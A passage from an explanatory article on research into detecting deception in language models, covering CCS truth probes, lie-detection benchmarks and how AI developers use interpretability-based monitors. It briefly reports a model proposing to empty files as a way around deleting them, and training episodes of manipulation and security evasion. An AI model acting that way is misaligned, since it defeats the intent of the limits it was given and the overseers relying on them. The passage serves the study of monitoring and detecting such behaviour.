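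These careers are better evidence of influence than a shared equation, because the same people kept working on the problem as they moved from truth probes to lie detection. They are weaker evidence about whether work on CCS sped up lie-detection research, since someone interested in dishonest models might have built a benchmark for them without ever having worked on CCS.

Owain Evans came to lie detection from work on truthfulness, without going through CCS or probes. He co-wrote TruthfulQA and then the paper on detecting lies by asking unrelated questions.

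### Use by AI developers

Published documents contain little about deception probes in use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of being tested. These experiments, which include evaluations of deception and sycophancy, are closer to ITI than to a lie detector.

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, Anthropic automatically flagged training transcripts in which certain internal features were unusually active. A separate network had learned these features by breaking activations into many components. One feature, which the summary describes as guilt and shame over wrongdoing, became active when the model proposed emptying files as a way around deleting them. The system found episodes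 of manipulation and security evasion, which people also want lie detectors to catch, but it did not test whether a statement matched the model's belief.

Hollinsworth and colleagues say the best monitoring in use is text-based, citing an OpenAI monitor that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. They also mention probes in production systems, but don't say that these look for deception. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from FAR.AI, calls for developers to be more open about how they detect deception during training and after release.
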